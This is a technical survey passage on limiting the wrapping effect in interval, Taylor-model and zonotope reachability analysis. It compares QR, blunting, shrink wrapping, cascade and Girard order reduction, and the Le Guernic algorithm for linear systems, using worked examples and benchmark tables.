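The method rescales the columns of TBₖ₋₁ to length 1 and computes their QR factorization. It then adds to each column a small multiple ε of the corresponding column of Qₖ and rescales again. If two columns in the plane are almost parallel, say both close to (1, 0), the second becomes roughly (1, ε). A blunting factor of ε = 0.3 keeps them about 17 degrees apart, while ε = 0.001 leaves less than a tenth of a degree between them. The method is the same as the parallelepiped method when ε = 0 and approaches the QR method as ε grows.

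Nedialkov and colleagues show that the blunting recursion also has triangular matrices when T is constant. If the eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes, the diagonals of the long products match those of QR up to bounded factors. For ε = 1, these factors lie between 0.5 and 2, so both methods have the same exponential growth rate. For ε = 0.001, the value Berz and Makino suggested, they can range from about 0.001 to 1,001. The smaller ε also weakens the guarantee against ill-conditioned matrices. In m dimensions, the paper's bound on the size of the inverse is 2 · 3ᵐ⁻¹ for ε = 1, but roughly 1,000ᵐ for ε = 0.001.

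The experiments compared how much each method magnified the local error of the first step. On a five-dimensional system with eigenvalues −1, −3, −5, −7 and −9, blunting was consistently worse than QR, and small blunting factors were the worst. When the eigenvalues were four copies of −3 and one −1, with larger entries above the diagonal, blunting became better than QR after about 40 steps, and small factors were then the best. On a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues 1 to 5, blunting with ε up to 0.5 was better than QR for about 280 steps. After that, the two performed almost the same, except that blunting with ε = 0.001 was worse. Where a complex pair of eigenvalues dominated, small factors were substantially better than QR.

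The paper also constructs a stiff system, in which one component decays slowly and the others very fast, to make the blunted matrices ill-conditioned. Small blunting factors then magnified the error far more than QR did. This disadvantage became much smaller when the system's coordinates were rotated, even though rotation leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and the paper has no sound explanation for this. It concludes that there is no clear winner and that choosing a good blunting factor is difficult. Its theory also omits column sorting, which practical QR programs use.

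Goldsztejn and Ishii use a simpler compromise. Their program keeps TBₖ₋₁ if its condition number is at most 100 and otherwise replaces its columns with perpendicular ones. In their experiments, the limit of 100 worked well on average, and the rule was more efficient than an earlier switching strategy.

### A six-step cycle that defeats QR

The eigenvalue analysis assumes that every step uses the same matrix. Kühn found a short sequence of different 2×2 matrices for which the QR method's overestimation grows exponentially. The sequence shears the plane along the x-axis, undoes the shear, doubles x, shears along the y-axis, undoes that shear, and halves x. The product of these maps is the identity, so every set returns to its original position and size.

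In the plane, Lohner's method with sorting encloses each parallelogram in the smallest rectangle with a side along the parallelogram's longest edge. The table shows how a square with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) changes over one cycle, with no local errors.

| Map | Generators after the map | Generators of the new rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Add y to x | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, −0.5) |
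| Subtract y from x | (0, 1.5), (1, −0.5) | (0, 2), (1, 0) |
| Double x | (0, 2), (2, 0) | (0, 2), (2, 0) |
| Add x to y | (0, 2), (2, 2) | (3, 3), (1, −1) |
| Subtract x from y | (3, 0), (1, −2) | (4, 0), (0, 2) |
| Halve x | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (2, 0), (0, 2) |

Each shear slants the square, and the method wraps the result in a rectangle along the diagonal. Undoing the shear slants that rectangle, so the method wraps it again. Together, the two wrappings double one side. After the first shear and its inverse, the vertical side has doubled, and stretching x makes the enclosure square again. The second shear and its inverse double the horizontal side, which the last map halves. The final square has half-width 2, and the next cycle doubles it again. After 1,000 steps, the enclosure is about 10⁵⁰ times too wide.

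Carrying the starting set separately does not help for long, because the recursion doubles local errors too. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ in both coordinates grows to 1 after about 320 steps.

The parallelepiped method has no difficulty here. Its matrix Bₖ is the product of the maps so far, which returns to the identity after each cycle and never has a condition number above 4.3. Local errors of half-width δ then add at most 7δ per cycle to the half-widths of rₖ. Goldsztejn and Ishii's rule would never switch to perpendicular columns on this sequence, so it would give the same result. (Zonotopes with enough generators also avoid the doubling.)

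Sorting the columns causes the exponential growth in this example. If QR keeps them in their original order, one side grows by 2.5 per cycle and the other stays the same, so the longer half-width is 416 after 996 steps. But a fixed order can work poorly elsewhere, as the rectangles with areas of 44 and 240 show. Kühn still describes QR with sorting as the method generally considered best for all purposes, and says that it is very effective for pure rotations and gives linear overestimation for average problems.

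### Taylor models

All the methods so far enclose the reachable set in a convex shape with flat sides. A nonlinear system can bend a box into a crescent, and any convex enclosure must also cover the empty space inside the crescent's curve. Berz and Makino's Taylor models avoid this by describing the set with polynomials.

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and a remainder interval I. It represents a function f on a box if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112] is a Taylor model of eˣ for x between −0.693 and 0.693. To multiply two models, a program multiplies the polynomials symbolically, keeps the terms up to a chosen degree, and bounds the rest with an interval. For a system, each coordinate has its own polynomial, and the remainder intervals together form a box. An affine form is similar to a Taylor model of degree 1, but affine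 arithmetic gives each new error its own symbol instead of collecting the errors in a box.

Neher and colleagues demonstrate the method on du/dt = v and dv/dt = u², starting from u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, where a and b lie in [−0.05, 0.05]. After 0.1 units of time, the states satisfy

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.000051, 0.000079],

v = −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a² + [−0.000176, 0.000161].

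The polynomials describe how each state depends on its starting point, and the term 0.1a² gives the set a curved edge. In a longer run with Taylor expansions of order 18, the enclosures from AWA's QR method began to grow rapidly near time 2.8, and AWA stopped at 3.75. Berz and Makino's program COSY Infinity, which used Taylor models, continued to time 6.

The remainder box can still wrap. In the simplest version of the method, it passes from step to step as in Moore's direct method. On the three linear test problems above, this version ended with intervals ranging from ±10²² to ±10⁴⁴ for a coordinate that the QR methods enclosed to within about 0.003. Neher and colleagues could not explain why it failed on the contraction problem, even though plain boxes succeeded there.

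Berz and Makino proposed two remedies, preconditioning and shrink wrapping. Preconditioning represents the set as the composition of two Taylor models and advances only the outer one. After each step, the program chooses a new linear part for the outer model. For linear systems, if this linear part is TBₖ₋₁ or Qₖ, the remainder box follows the recursion for rₖ with the same choice of directions. The QR version succeeded on all three test problems.

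### Shrink wrapping and the flaw in its theorem

Shrink wrapping removes the remainder box by enlarging the polynomial until it covers the box too. The new set is at least as large as the old one, but the program can track all of it symbolically. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) illustrates the gain with the model x + [−δ, δ] for x in [−1, 1]. With δ = 0.1, squaring the model gives the range [−0.21, 1.21], because the arithmetic treats the two copies of the remainder as independent. Shrink wrapping first replaces the model with 1.1x, which has the same range, and squaring that gives [0, 1.21]. Bünger notes that the evidence for the method's benefits is numerical and that a complete error analysis is still missing.

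To apply it, a program subtracts the constant term and multiplies by the inverse of the linear part, so that the polynomial map becomes M(x) = x + S(x) with a small S. The variables range over the cube C = [−1, 1]ⁿ. If |S| is at most s, its partial derivatives are at most t in absolute value, and the remainder lies in [−d, d] in each coordinate, Berz and Makino's factor is

q = 1 + d / ((1 − (n − 1)t)(1 − s)).

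Their theorem states that qM(C) contains M(C) together with its remainder. The proof uses the cube of half-width 1 − s, which lies inside M(C). Multiplying by q moves the sides of this cube outwards by (q − 1)(1 − s), and they conclude that the boundary of M(C) moves outwards by at least as much in every coordinate direction.

Bünger found that this conclusion can fail when the boundary is curved. In his first counterexample, M maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99). With s = 0.99, t = 0.48 and d = 0.0052, the formula gives q = 2. The upper edge of M(C) ends on the right at (1, 0.25). Doubling the set moves the edge point (0.5, 0.07) to (1, 0.14), which is now the highest point with first coordinate 1. The doubled set therefore does not contain (1, 0.25), which belonged to the original set even without the remainder.

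This example has a large constant term, which the normalization would remove. Bünger's second counterexample replaces S with (0, α(x₁² − x₂²)), which has neither constant nor linear terms. The theorem fails for every α between 0 and ¼ and every d up to 1/20. For α = 0.1 and d = 0.005, the enlarged set falls short by about 0.0004 at one corner. This gap is too small to see in a plot of the whole set, but it makes the procedure unsound. Two solvers for differential equations, COSY-VI by Berz and Makino and RIOT by Ingo Eble, used shrink wrapping in this form, so their results with it were not guaranteed.

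Bünger's correction enlarges the domain instead of the result. It replaces p(x) with p(qx), which amounts to evaluating the original polynomial on a larger cube. In the simplest version, the remainder has half-width r in every coordinate, and the derivatives of S are at most t < 1/n on the enlarged cube. Then

q = 1 + r/(1 − nt)

is sufficient. To prove this, take any x̂ in C and any v in the remainder box. The proof needs a point x in the enlarged cube with M(x) = M(x̂) + v, which is the same as x = M(x̂) − S(x) + v. The right-hand side differs from x̂ by S(x̂) − S(x) + v. For x within q − 1 of x̂ in every coordinate, this difference is at most nt(q − 1) + r, which equals q − 1. The right-hand side therefore maps a cube around x̂ into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution.

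A refined version uses a separate factor for each coordinate. In the first counterexample, factors of 1.0052 and 1.0078 are enough, whereas the faulty theorem doubled the whole set and still did not enclose everything it had to. The corrected method still depends on an inverse. For linear systems, shrink wrapping enlarges the set much as the parallelepiped method does and fails for the same reason. In Neher and colleagues' tests, the original version succeeded on the rotation problem but produced bounds above 10¹⁰⁰ on the other two.

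Bünger implemented the corrected method in a solver called verifyode and tested it on the orbit of the asteroid 1997 XF11. After 5.5 years, verifyode gave the tightest bounds of the programs that got that far. Its interval for the first position coordinate was 0.00012 wide, compared with 0.00015 for COSY-VI with QR preconditioning and blunting, 0.0009 for AWA and 0.009 for RIOT. COSY-VI with shrink wrapping alone could not get that far. Over longer periods, preconditioning mattered more. COSY-VI with QR and blunting followed the orbit for 23 years, while verifyode, which did not yet have preconditioning, stopped after about 7.6 years and AWA after about 7.4. (Bünger added it later and describes several variants in *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (2021).)

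AWA took about 5 seconds to compute the 5.5-year orbit, while the Taylor-model programs took between 1 and 31 hours, although not all ran on the same computer. The extra computation helps most clearly when the starting set is large and the system is strongly nonlinear. On a predator–prey model with starting intervals 0.1 wide, AWA could not complete one cycle of about 5.5 time units. Verifyode completed it in 11 seconds, with final intervals 0.47 wide for the prey and 0.13 for the predator.

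## Using zonotopes and limiting their generators

A parallelotope has only n generators, so a program must merge each new local error into the old shape at once. A zonotope can store the error separately. If the current set has generator matrix G, a linear step T followed by an error box with half-widths d gives the generators TG together with the columns of D, the diagonal matrix with d on its diagonal. After k steps from a starting zonotope with generators G₀, the generators are

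Dₖ, TₖDₖ₋₁, TₖTₖ₋₁Dₖ₋₂, …, Tₖ⋯T₁G₀.

The program multiplies the matrices before it takes any absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel and no wrapping occurs. The error from step j adds exactly |Tₖ⋯Tⱼ₊₁|dⱼ to the half-widths of the interval hull. For a nonlinear map, Kühn uses the matrix of derivatives at the centre as T and enlarges D to cover the linearization error.

The disadvantage is that each step adds n generators, so a computation that starts from a box has (k + 1)n of them after k steps. Storage grows in proportion to k, and total work in proportion to k². Both are still far less than a list of corners would need. Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006) report in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* that the exact set after 99 steps in five dimensions can have more than 700 million corners. If the disturbances at each step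 form a box, the zonotope needs 500 generators.

The list grows much faster when the matrix T is uncertain, for example because an engineer has estimated it from noisy measurements. If γ generator matrices describe the uncertainty in T, each step multiplies the number of generators by at least 1 + γ, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. With γ = 10, a zonotope that starts with 10 generators has more than a million after five steps.

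Order reduction keeps the list of generators short, but it brings wrapping back because later steps also move the points it adds. How fast the excess grows depends on which generators the program merges and how often.

### Kühn's cascade reduction

Kühn's cascade reduction divides the generators into m blocks, each an n × n matrix. The zonotope is the Minkowski sum of the sets that the blocks describe, and its order is m. The size of a block is its largest row sum of absolute values, which is also the largest half-width of its interval hull. After a linear step there are m + 1 blocks (the new error E and the m old blocks multiplied by T), so the program has to merge some of them. It boxes them, replacing them with their joint interval hull.

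Boxing a block adds an excess roughly in proportion to the block's size. With two blocks, merging E with the smaller one at each step generally brings back the exponential growth. E makes that block grow until the other is smaller, so the program ends up boxing each block about every second step, and large blocks wrap almost as often as small ones.

Kühn instead keeps one block large and boxes it rarely. His rule for two blocks is:

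- If E and the first block together are no larger than the second block, box E with the first block and leave the second alone.
- Otherwise, box everything into the second block and set the first block to zero.

In his example, T and E are both the identity matrix I, and both blocks start at zero. The table gives the sizes after multiplication by T.

| Step | E plus first block | Second block | Boxed | New blocks |
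|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | everything | 0, I |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | E and first block | I, I |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | everything | 0, 3I |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | E and first block | I, 3I |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | E and first block | 2I, 3I |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | E and first block | 3I, 3I |

In step 7, E and the first block have size 4, so the program boxes everything into 7I. It next does so in steps 15 and 31. No wrapping occurs in this example, because T leaves every box as it is, but the example shows how the program waits longer and longer before boxing the large block again.

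To see the benefit, suppose the state starts at a single point, and each step rotates it by 30 degrees and adds an error box of half-width 1. The table gives the half-width of the interval hull.

| Method | After 24 steps | After 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction (exact) | 29.9 | 59.7 |
| Cascade with two blocks | 69.7 | 469 |
| Two blocks, boxed alternately | 266 | 11,515 |
| A single box | 4,867 | 8.7 million |

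With more than two blocks, the program finds the last block that is smaller than E and all the blocks before it combined. It boxes E and every block up to and including that one, stores the result there and sets the earlier blocks to zero. If no block qualifies, it boxes only E and the first block. For example, take T = E = I again, with blocks I, I and 4I. E and the first block have combined size 2, which is larger than the second block, but E and the first two blocks have combined size 3, which is smaller than the third. The program therefore boxes E and the first two blocks, and the new blocks are 0, 3I and 4I. After another step they are I, 3I and 4I. In the next step, E and the first two blocks have combined size 5, which is larger than the third block, so the program boxes everything into a third block of 9I.

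### Why the excess grows slowly

Kühn proves a bound on the excess under two conditions. Every error block has size at most δ, and every product of successive step matrices has size at most some constant M. The second condition rules out unstable systems. The distance between the reduced zonotope and the exact, unreduced one is then at most

δ · c₁ · exp(c₂k^(1/m))

after k steps, where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on k or δ. For m = 1 this is the exponential growth of plain boxes. For larger m the bound grows more slowly than any exponential, though still faster than any power of k.

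The 30-degree rotation shows where the square root comes from. With two blocks, the program boxes everything in steps 3, 6, 12, 21, 33 and 48, at gaps of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 steps. Each of these boxings multiplies the large block by less than 3. Between boxings, the large block only rotates, while the small block grows like a plain box, by a factor of about 1.37 per step, so the small block needs about three more steps each time to catch up with the large one. After r complete boxings, roughly 1.5r² steps have passed, so over k steps r grows like √k and the size of the set like exp(c√k).

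The general proof is by induction on m. Between two complete boxings, the first m − 1 blocks behave exactly like an (m − 1)-block cascade, so the induction hypothesis limits their growth to about exp(ck^(1/(m−1))). If the last block has size S, they need at least about (ln S)^(m−1) steps to reach that size. Each complete boxing multiplies S by at most a fixed factor, so ln S is at most proportional to the number r of complete boxings so far. The r-th wait between complete boxings is then about r^(m−1) steps, so the first r waits total about rᵐ steps, and r is at most proportional to k^(1/m).

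The theorem covers only the excess due to reduction, with the error blocks taken as given. In a nonlinear system, a larger enclosure also produces larger error blocks, because the map deviates further from its linear approximation. Kühn gives a version for floating-point arithmetic that adds the rounding errors of all the matrix products to the newly boxed block, but he leaves open whether the bound still holds for that version. He also argues that a good asymptotic bound matters less than good results on typical problems.

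### Tests on maps and the Lorenz system

Kühn ran 1,000 steps of the six-map cycle on which the QR method doubles the set every six steps. The starting set and every error box had half-width 10⁻¹⁰. With m = 10, the lowest points of the radius curve rose linearly by 10⁻¹⁰ per step. No method could do better, since each step adds an error of that size. With m = 3, the radius jumped visibly near steps 400, 550 and 800, when the program boxed the largest block.

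A second test compared the cascade with logarithmic multiplication, which multiplies the matrices of successive steps in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on. Each matrix rotated the state and shrank it by an uncertain factor between 0.97 and 0.98. After 5,000 steps, the cascade's bounds had shrunk by similar amounts for all angles between 1 and 44 degrees. Logarithmic multiplication missed the decay at 30 degrees but did much better at 27 and 33. Each round of pairing doubles the rotation angle, so 30 degrees becomes 60, 120 and then 240, all 30 degrees from the nearest multiple of 90, where boxes would fit.

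The Hénon map is nonlinear and, with Kühn's parameters, sends (x, y) to (1 − 2.4x² + y, −x) and preserves area. Its error block grows with the square of the set's radius, so the enclosure can deteriorate quickly once the set is large. Starting from a radius of 10⁻¹⁴, the cascade with m = 10 gave results similar to logarithmic multiplication for about 5,000 steps, and better ones once the radius exceeded 10⁻⁷. With m = 15, the cascade completed more than 33,000 steps. A higher m does not always give a smaller set in every direction. In a run of 500 steps from radius 10⁻⁶, the enclosure for m = 6 did not contain the one for m = 7.

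For the Lorenz system, a set of three differential equations with chaotic solutions, Kühn computed 933 steps from a small ball around a point on a periodic solution. Raising m reduced the growth of the bounds at first, but further increases made no difference. The periodic solution is unstable, so the remaining growth was that of the reachable set itself.

The work per step is proportional to m on one processor. Kühn found that values of m between 3 and 15 were typical, and suggested that a future version adjust m during the computation.

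### Girard's rule

Many current programs select individual generators instead of whole blocks. The standard rule, from Girard's *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes* (2005), scores each generator by the sum of the absolute values of its entries minus the largest of them. A generator parallel to an axis scores 0, and boxing it changes nothing. To reach order ρ, the program keeps the (ρ − 1)n generators with the highest scores and boxes the rest into at most n new generators.

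Suppose a zonotope in the plane has five generators and the target is order 2. The program can keep only two of the generators and has to enclose the other three in a box.

| Generator | Score | Length | Girard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.1) | 0.1 | 4.00 | box |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | 1.02 | box |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | box |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 3.16 | keep |
| (1.5, 2) | 1.5 | 2.50 | keep |

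The joint hull of the three boxed generators has half-widths 4 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 4.7 and 0.1 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.6. The reduced zonotope has the generators (3, 1), (1.5, 2), (4.7, 0) and (0, 1.6), and its area is 10% larger than the original zonotope's. Combastel's variant boxes the shortest generators instead. Here it would keep (4, 0.1), which is almost parallel to an axis, and box (1.5, 2), which is not, so the area would grow by 26%.

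The interval hull is the same in all three cases, with half-widths 9.2 and 4.6, because boxing preserves the row sums of absolute values. A program that monitors only the hull therefore detects no loss until after the next map. Krsmanović and colleagues measure the loss by the increase in the sum of the hull's half-widths one step later. Boxing the generator (1, 1) before a 45-degree rotation increases this sum by 1.41, because the rotated box has half-widths of 1.41 in both coordinates, while the rotated generator would have 0 in one of them. Boxing (1, 0) does not increase the sum.

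### Choosing better directions for the box

The surplus generators can also be enclosed in a rotated box, which can be much smaller than their interval hull. For the generators (1, 1) and (1, 0.8), the interval hull has area 14.4, the smallest rectangle with sides at 45 degrees to the axes has area 1.52, and the parallelogram they span has area 0.8. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds suitable directions for the box. The program computes GGᵀ, where the columns of G are the surplus generators, takes its eigenvectors as perpendicular axes, forms the interval hull in those coordinates and rotates the result back.

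Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff compared this method with several others in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (2017). For each combination of dimension and order, they generated 100 zonotopes with generators of random direction and length, and reduced each zonotope to order 1. The table gives the average of the n-th root of the volume ratio, which measures the excess per dimension.

| Method | 3 dimensions, order 2 | 6 dimensions, order 2 | 6 dimensions, order 6 | Time for the last case |
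|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval hull | 1.65 | 2.11 | 1.67 | under 0.5 ms |
| PCA | 1.37 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 1 ms |
| Clustering | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.47 | 0.18 s |
| Exhaustive search | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 556 s |
| Volume optimization | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 3.4 s |

The clustering method groups generators that point in similar directions and gives the parallelotope one edge direction per group. Rare failures worsen its average in the last case, and the worst of them had a ratio of 21.8. Exhaustive search tries every choice of n generators as edge directions and keeps the parallelotope with the smallest volume. Volume optimization adjusts all the edges numerically, starting from the PCA result.

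A modest ratio per dimension can mean a large excess volume. For example, a ratio of 2.11 in six dimensions means the volume is about 88 times too large. In 20 or more dimensions, only the interval hull and PCA were fast enough. For zonotopes of order 10 in 60 dimensions, PCA's ratio was only 7.6% lower than the hull's, but over 60 dimensions this makes its volume less than 1% of the hull's. PCA's advantage disappears when the generators point evenly in all directions. At order 300 in 15 dimensions, the two methods were practically equal.

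Xie and Alanwar rotate the coordinates before applying Girard's reduction, which keeps some generators unchanged. They prove that the PCA axes of the surplus generators minimize an upper bound on the volume of the new box. In a five-dimensional example with an estimated system matrix, rotating before a single reduction cut the volume from 1,438 to 5.88. The proof does not guarantee a smaller zonotope, because the zonotope's volume also depends on how the new box combines with the kept generators. However, any rotation gives a sound enclosure, so a program can compute the reductions with and without rotation and intersect the results. Storing the intersection requires additional equations that restrict the coefficients.

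Another approach merges generators that point in almost the same direction by adding them together. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (2026) first applies a linear map that makes the zonotope roughly round, then merges the generators and reverses the map. Merging alone shrinks the set, so a safety proof would have to scale the result up slightly. (Reductions from the inside have uses of their own, and Lützow, Kochdumper and Althoff (2025) develop several in *Underapproximative Methods for the Order Reduction of Zonotopes*.)

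This approach is attractive because its error is relative to the size of the set. If the reduced set, centred at the origin, lies within 1 + ε times the original, this remains true after applying any linear map or adding any error box to both. After k reductions the factor is at most (1 + ε)ᵏ, whatever the matrices are, so choosing ε = 1/k keeps it below 2.72. But the number of directions the program must distinguish grows exponentially with the dimension, so the approach is practical only for small systems.

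### Reducing again and again

Kopetzki and colleagues tested single reductions, but a reachability program reduces after almost every step. Krsmanović and colleagues tested four established methods in full computations on eleven nonlinear scenarios, each with maximum orders of 3, 5, 10 and 20. Girard's rule completed 43 of the 44 runs, Combastel's variant 39 and PCA only 18. PCA had been consistently tighter than the interval hull in single reductions, so a tighter shape at one step can still be a poor starting point for the next.

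The fourth method, due to Scott and colleagues, completed only 9 runs. It absorbs surplus generators into the ones it keeps instead of boxing them. It chooses n generators as a basis, writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, and lengthens the basis generators to cover it. This works well if the basis generators are close to perpendicular. But if they are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the tiny generator (0, 0.1) equals the second minus the first, so absorbing it doubles the length of both. Thin parallelotopes fail in the same way when they have to enclose new local errors.

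Krsmanović and colleagues' method, RAZeR, decides separately whether to box or absorb each surplus generator. It uses the next step's matrix to estimate the hull after each option and chooses the one with the smaller estimate. It completed all 44 runs and took about 10% longer on average than the established methods. In 82% of cases it was at least as tight as the best of those four methods, and a user could not have known in advance which of them would be best. It was clearly worse on the JET benchmark, where its final enclosure at order 3 had size 0.159, compared with 0.0276 for Scott's method. The paper attributes this to poor predictions of the next matrix.

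An earlier approach, *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), treats the sequence of reductions as a control problem. At each step it simulates several future steps with different reduction methods and chooses the one that leads to the smallest predicted set. When Krsmanović and colleagues adapted it to their benchmarks, RAZeR matched or beat it in many scenarios and was on average 5 times as fast as the simplest version and 100 times as fast as the one that simulated the most steps. The controller tended to absorb generators while this enlarged the set only slightly, then switch to boxing once repeated absorption had distorted the shape. An occasional upright box can therefore help in a long computation because it restores perpendicular directions.

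### How to choose the order

Some computations need no reduction. A linear system with 10 coordinates and one error box per step has 10,010 generators after 1,000 steps, and the matrix products take about 500 million multiplications in total, which a modern laptop can do in about a second. Reduction becomes necessary when there are many more steps or coordinates, when the matrix is uncertain, or when the program has to evaluate nonlinear error terms on the full list of generators.

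When reduction is necessary, the gain from allowing a higher order varies widely. The table shows the size of the final enclosure under Girard's rule for four benchmarks from Krsmanović and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Order 3 | Order 5 | Order 10 | Order 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LALO-W05 | 1.69 | 0.203 | 0.092 | 0.061 |
| ROES | 24.8 | 7.93 | 4.53 | 3.59 |
| LORE | 0.371 | 0.292 | 0.270 | 0.267 |
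| GENE | 0.111 | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.107 |

On LALO-W05, raising the order from 3 to 5 made the enclosure eight times smaller, while on GENE even order 20 made it only 4% smaller. The running time hardly changed in either case. For systems of this size, it therefore makes sense to start at order 10 or 20 and lower the order only if the program is too slow.

If doubling the order and running the program again barely changes the result, reduction is no longer the main source of looseness. The remaining growth is either real, as in the Lorenz system, or comes from another source such as nonlinear error terms. A later section reports such a sweep for a learned tank model. Comparing a few steps with an unreduced run is a more direct test, because the difference is exactly the excess that reduction caused.

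The order need not stay fixed. In *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues (2022) limit the error of each reduction, and their program removes as many generators as that limit allows. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point of the reduced set to the nearest point of the original. Computing it exactly would take too long, so the program uses upper bounds that are easy to evaluate. The order then rises when the generators are hard to merge and falls when they are not. Linear maps can increase this distance in later steps, so an unstable system needs a stricter limit early on than it does later.

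## Avoiding the wrapping effect in linear systems

If a linear system has the same matrix and the same disturbance bounds at every step, a program can avoid the wrapping effect completely. Its reachable sets follow the recursion

Rₖ₊₁ = TRₖ ⊕ U, with R₀ = X₀,

where the input set U contains everything that disturbances and control inputs can add to the state in one step.

The usual way to limit the complexity of the sets is to enclose the right-hand side in a simpler shape at every step, but this causes the wrapping effect. Le Guernic and colleagues attribute the problem to alternating Minkowski sums with multiplication by the matrix. Each sum makes the set more complicated, so the program has to simplify it, and the multiplication then carries the simplification error forward.

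They note that most earlier work looked for a better simplification. For example, Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya choose each enclosure so that it touches the exact set in one direction, and they update this direction at every step to preserve the contact. These enclosures are much tighter than boxes, but their excess in other directions has no known bound. If a program uses several directions, they may also all turn towards the same vector.

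### Three sequences instead of one

Writing out the recursion gives

Rₖ = TᵏX₀ ⊕ U ⊕ TU ⊕ … ⊕ Tᵏ⁻¹U.

From Rₖ to Rₖ₊₁, only the first term changes, and one new term TᵏU appears. The other terms stay the same, so the program does not have to multiply them again. The algorithm that Le Guernic and colleagues presented in 2006 uses this fact. It starts with X₀, V₀ = U and S₀ = {0}, and repeats four operations:

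1. Add the latest input term to the accumulator: Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ Vₖ₋₁.
2. Move the initial set: Xₖ = TXₖ₋₁.
3. Move the input set: Vₖ = TVₖ₋₁.
4. Output Rₖ = Xₖ ⊕ Sₖ.

The matrix multiplies only Xₖ and Vₖ, which keep the same number of generators at every step and so never need reduction. The accumulator Sₖ keeps growing, but the matrix never multiplies it. With zonotopes, the total work is therefore proportional to the number of steps instead of its square.

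A program can also take the interval hull of each Vₖ₋₁ before adding it to the accumulator, and of Xₖ for the output. The accumulator is then a single box. Half-widths add under Minkowski sums, so the hull of a sum equals the sum of the hulls, and the output is exactly the interval hull of Rₖ. Other simplifications of the accumulator do cause errors, but if each one moves the boundary by at most ε, the total error after k steps is at most kε.

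### A stable rotation with inputs

Let T rotate the plane by 45 degrees and scale it by 0.9. The initial set is a square of half-width 1, and U is a square of half-width 0.1. The table compares the half-widths from the algorithm with those from boxing the whole set at every step.

| Step | Hull of Xₖ | Boxed Sₖ | Exact hull of Rₖ | Boxing every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.10 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
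| 2 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 1.34 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 1.13 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 170 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 21,180 |

Both methods give the same bounds after one step, because boxing does not loosen them until the matrix multiplies the box. After that, each step with boxing multiplies the half-width by about 1.27, as in the earlier example without inputs, and adds 0.1.

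In the accumulator, an input from i steps ago contributes 0.1 · 0.9ⁱ if i is even. If i is odd, its square is tilted by 45 degrees, and the contribution is √2 times as large. The sum tends to

0.1 · (1 + 0.9√2) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.20.

The initial set's contribution tends to zero, so this is also the limiting half-width of the reachable set's exact hull.

### Measured times

Le Guernic and colleagues tested a prototype on linear systems of various sizes, with 100 steps each.

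| Dimension | Time, exact zonotopes | Time, boxed accumulator | Memory, exact zonotopes | Memory, boxed accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 s | 0.01 s | 0.49 MB | 0.25 MB |
| 50 | 1.11 s | 0.91 s | 8.85 MB | 0.49 MB |
| 100 | 8.43 s | 8.08 s | 33.7 MB | 0.98 MB |
| 200 | 136 s | 131 s | 133 MB | 3.69 MB |

Enclosing the accumulator in a box hardly changes the running time, because most of that time goes to the same matrix products with or without the box. In five dimensions, 1,000 steps took 0.01 seconds.

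If the user needs only the largest value of one quantity ℓ·x, the program can transform the direction ℓ instead of the sets. The largest value of ℓ·Tu over all u in U equals the largest value of (Tᵀℓ)·u over the same set, so the program only has to multiply ℓ by the transposed matrix. Each step takes one matrix-vector product, plus the maximum of a linear function over X₀ and over U. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions* (Girard and Le Guernic, 2008) uses this method to bound one output of a 500-dimensional system for 100 steps in 0.28 seconds, compared with 85.9 seconds for the 2006 algorithm.

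The newer method also works when X₀ and U are ellipsoids or other bounded convex sets. Its speed advantage over zonotopes disappears when the user needs many directions. With 200 directions in 200 dimensions, the two algorithms took 11.1 and 11.4 seconds.

*Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) handles much larger systems by splitting the state into small blocks of coordinates. The method lost only a little accuracy on a continuous-time system with more than 10,000 variables, about 100 times as many as earlier approaches could handle.

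### Changing and uncertain matrices

The algorithm needs a fixed matrix and an input set of fixed shape and size. The centre of the input set may change over time in a known way, because the program can track the centre's effect as a single trajectory.

If the matrix changes from step to step, the input from step j contributes Tₖ⋯Tⱼ₊₁U at step k. The next matrix multiplies all these terms, so the program can no longer avoid multiplying the accumulator. It can still avoid wrapping by multiplying the full list of generators, as in the previous section, but this takes much more computation. Girard and Le Guernic point out that their faster method also requires a constant matrix. An earlier method by Varaiya handles changing matrices, but it uses different directions at each step, and over a long computation the directions for the early steps can become almost parallel.

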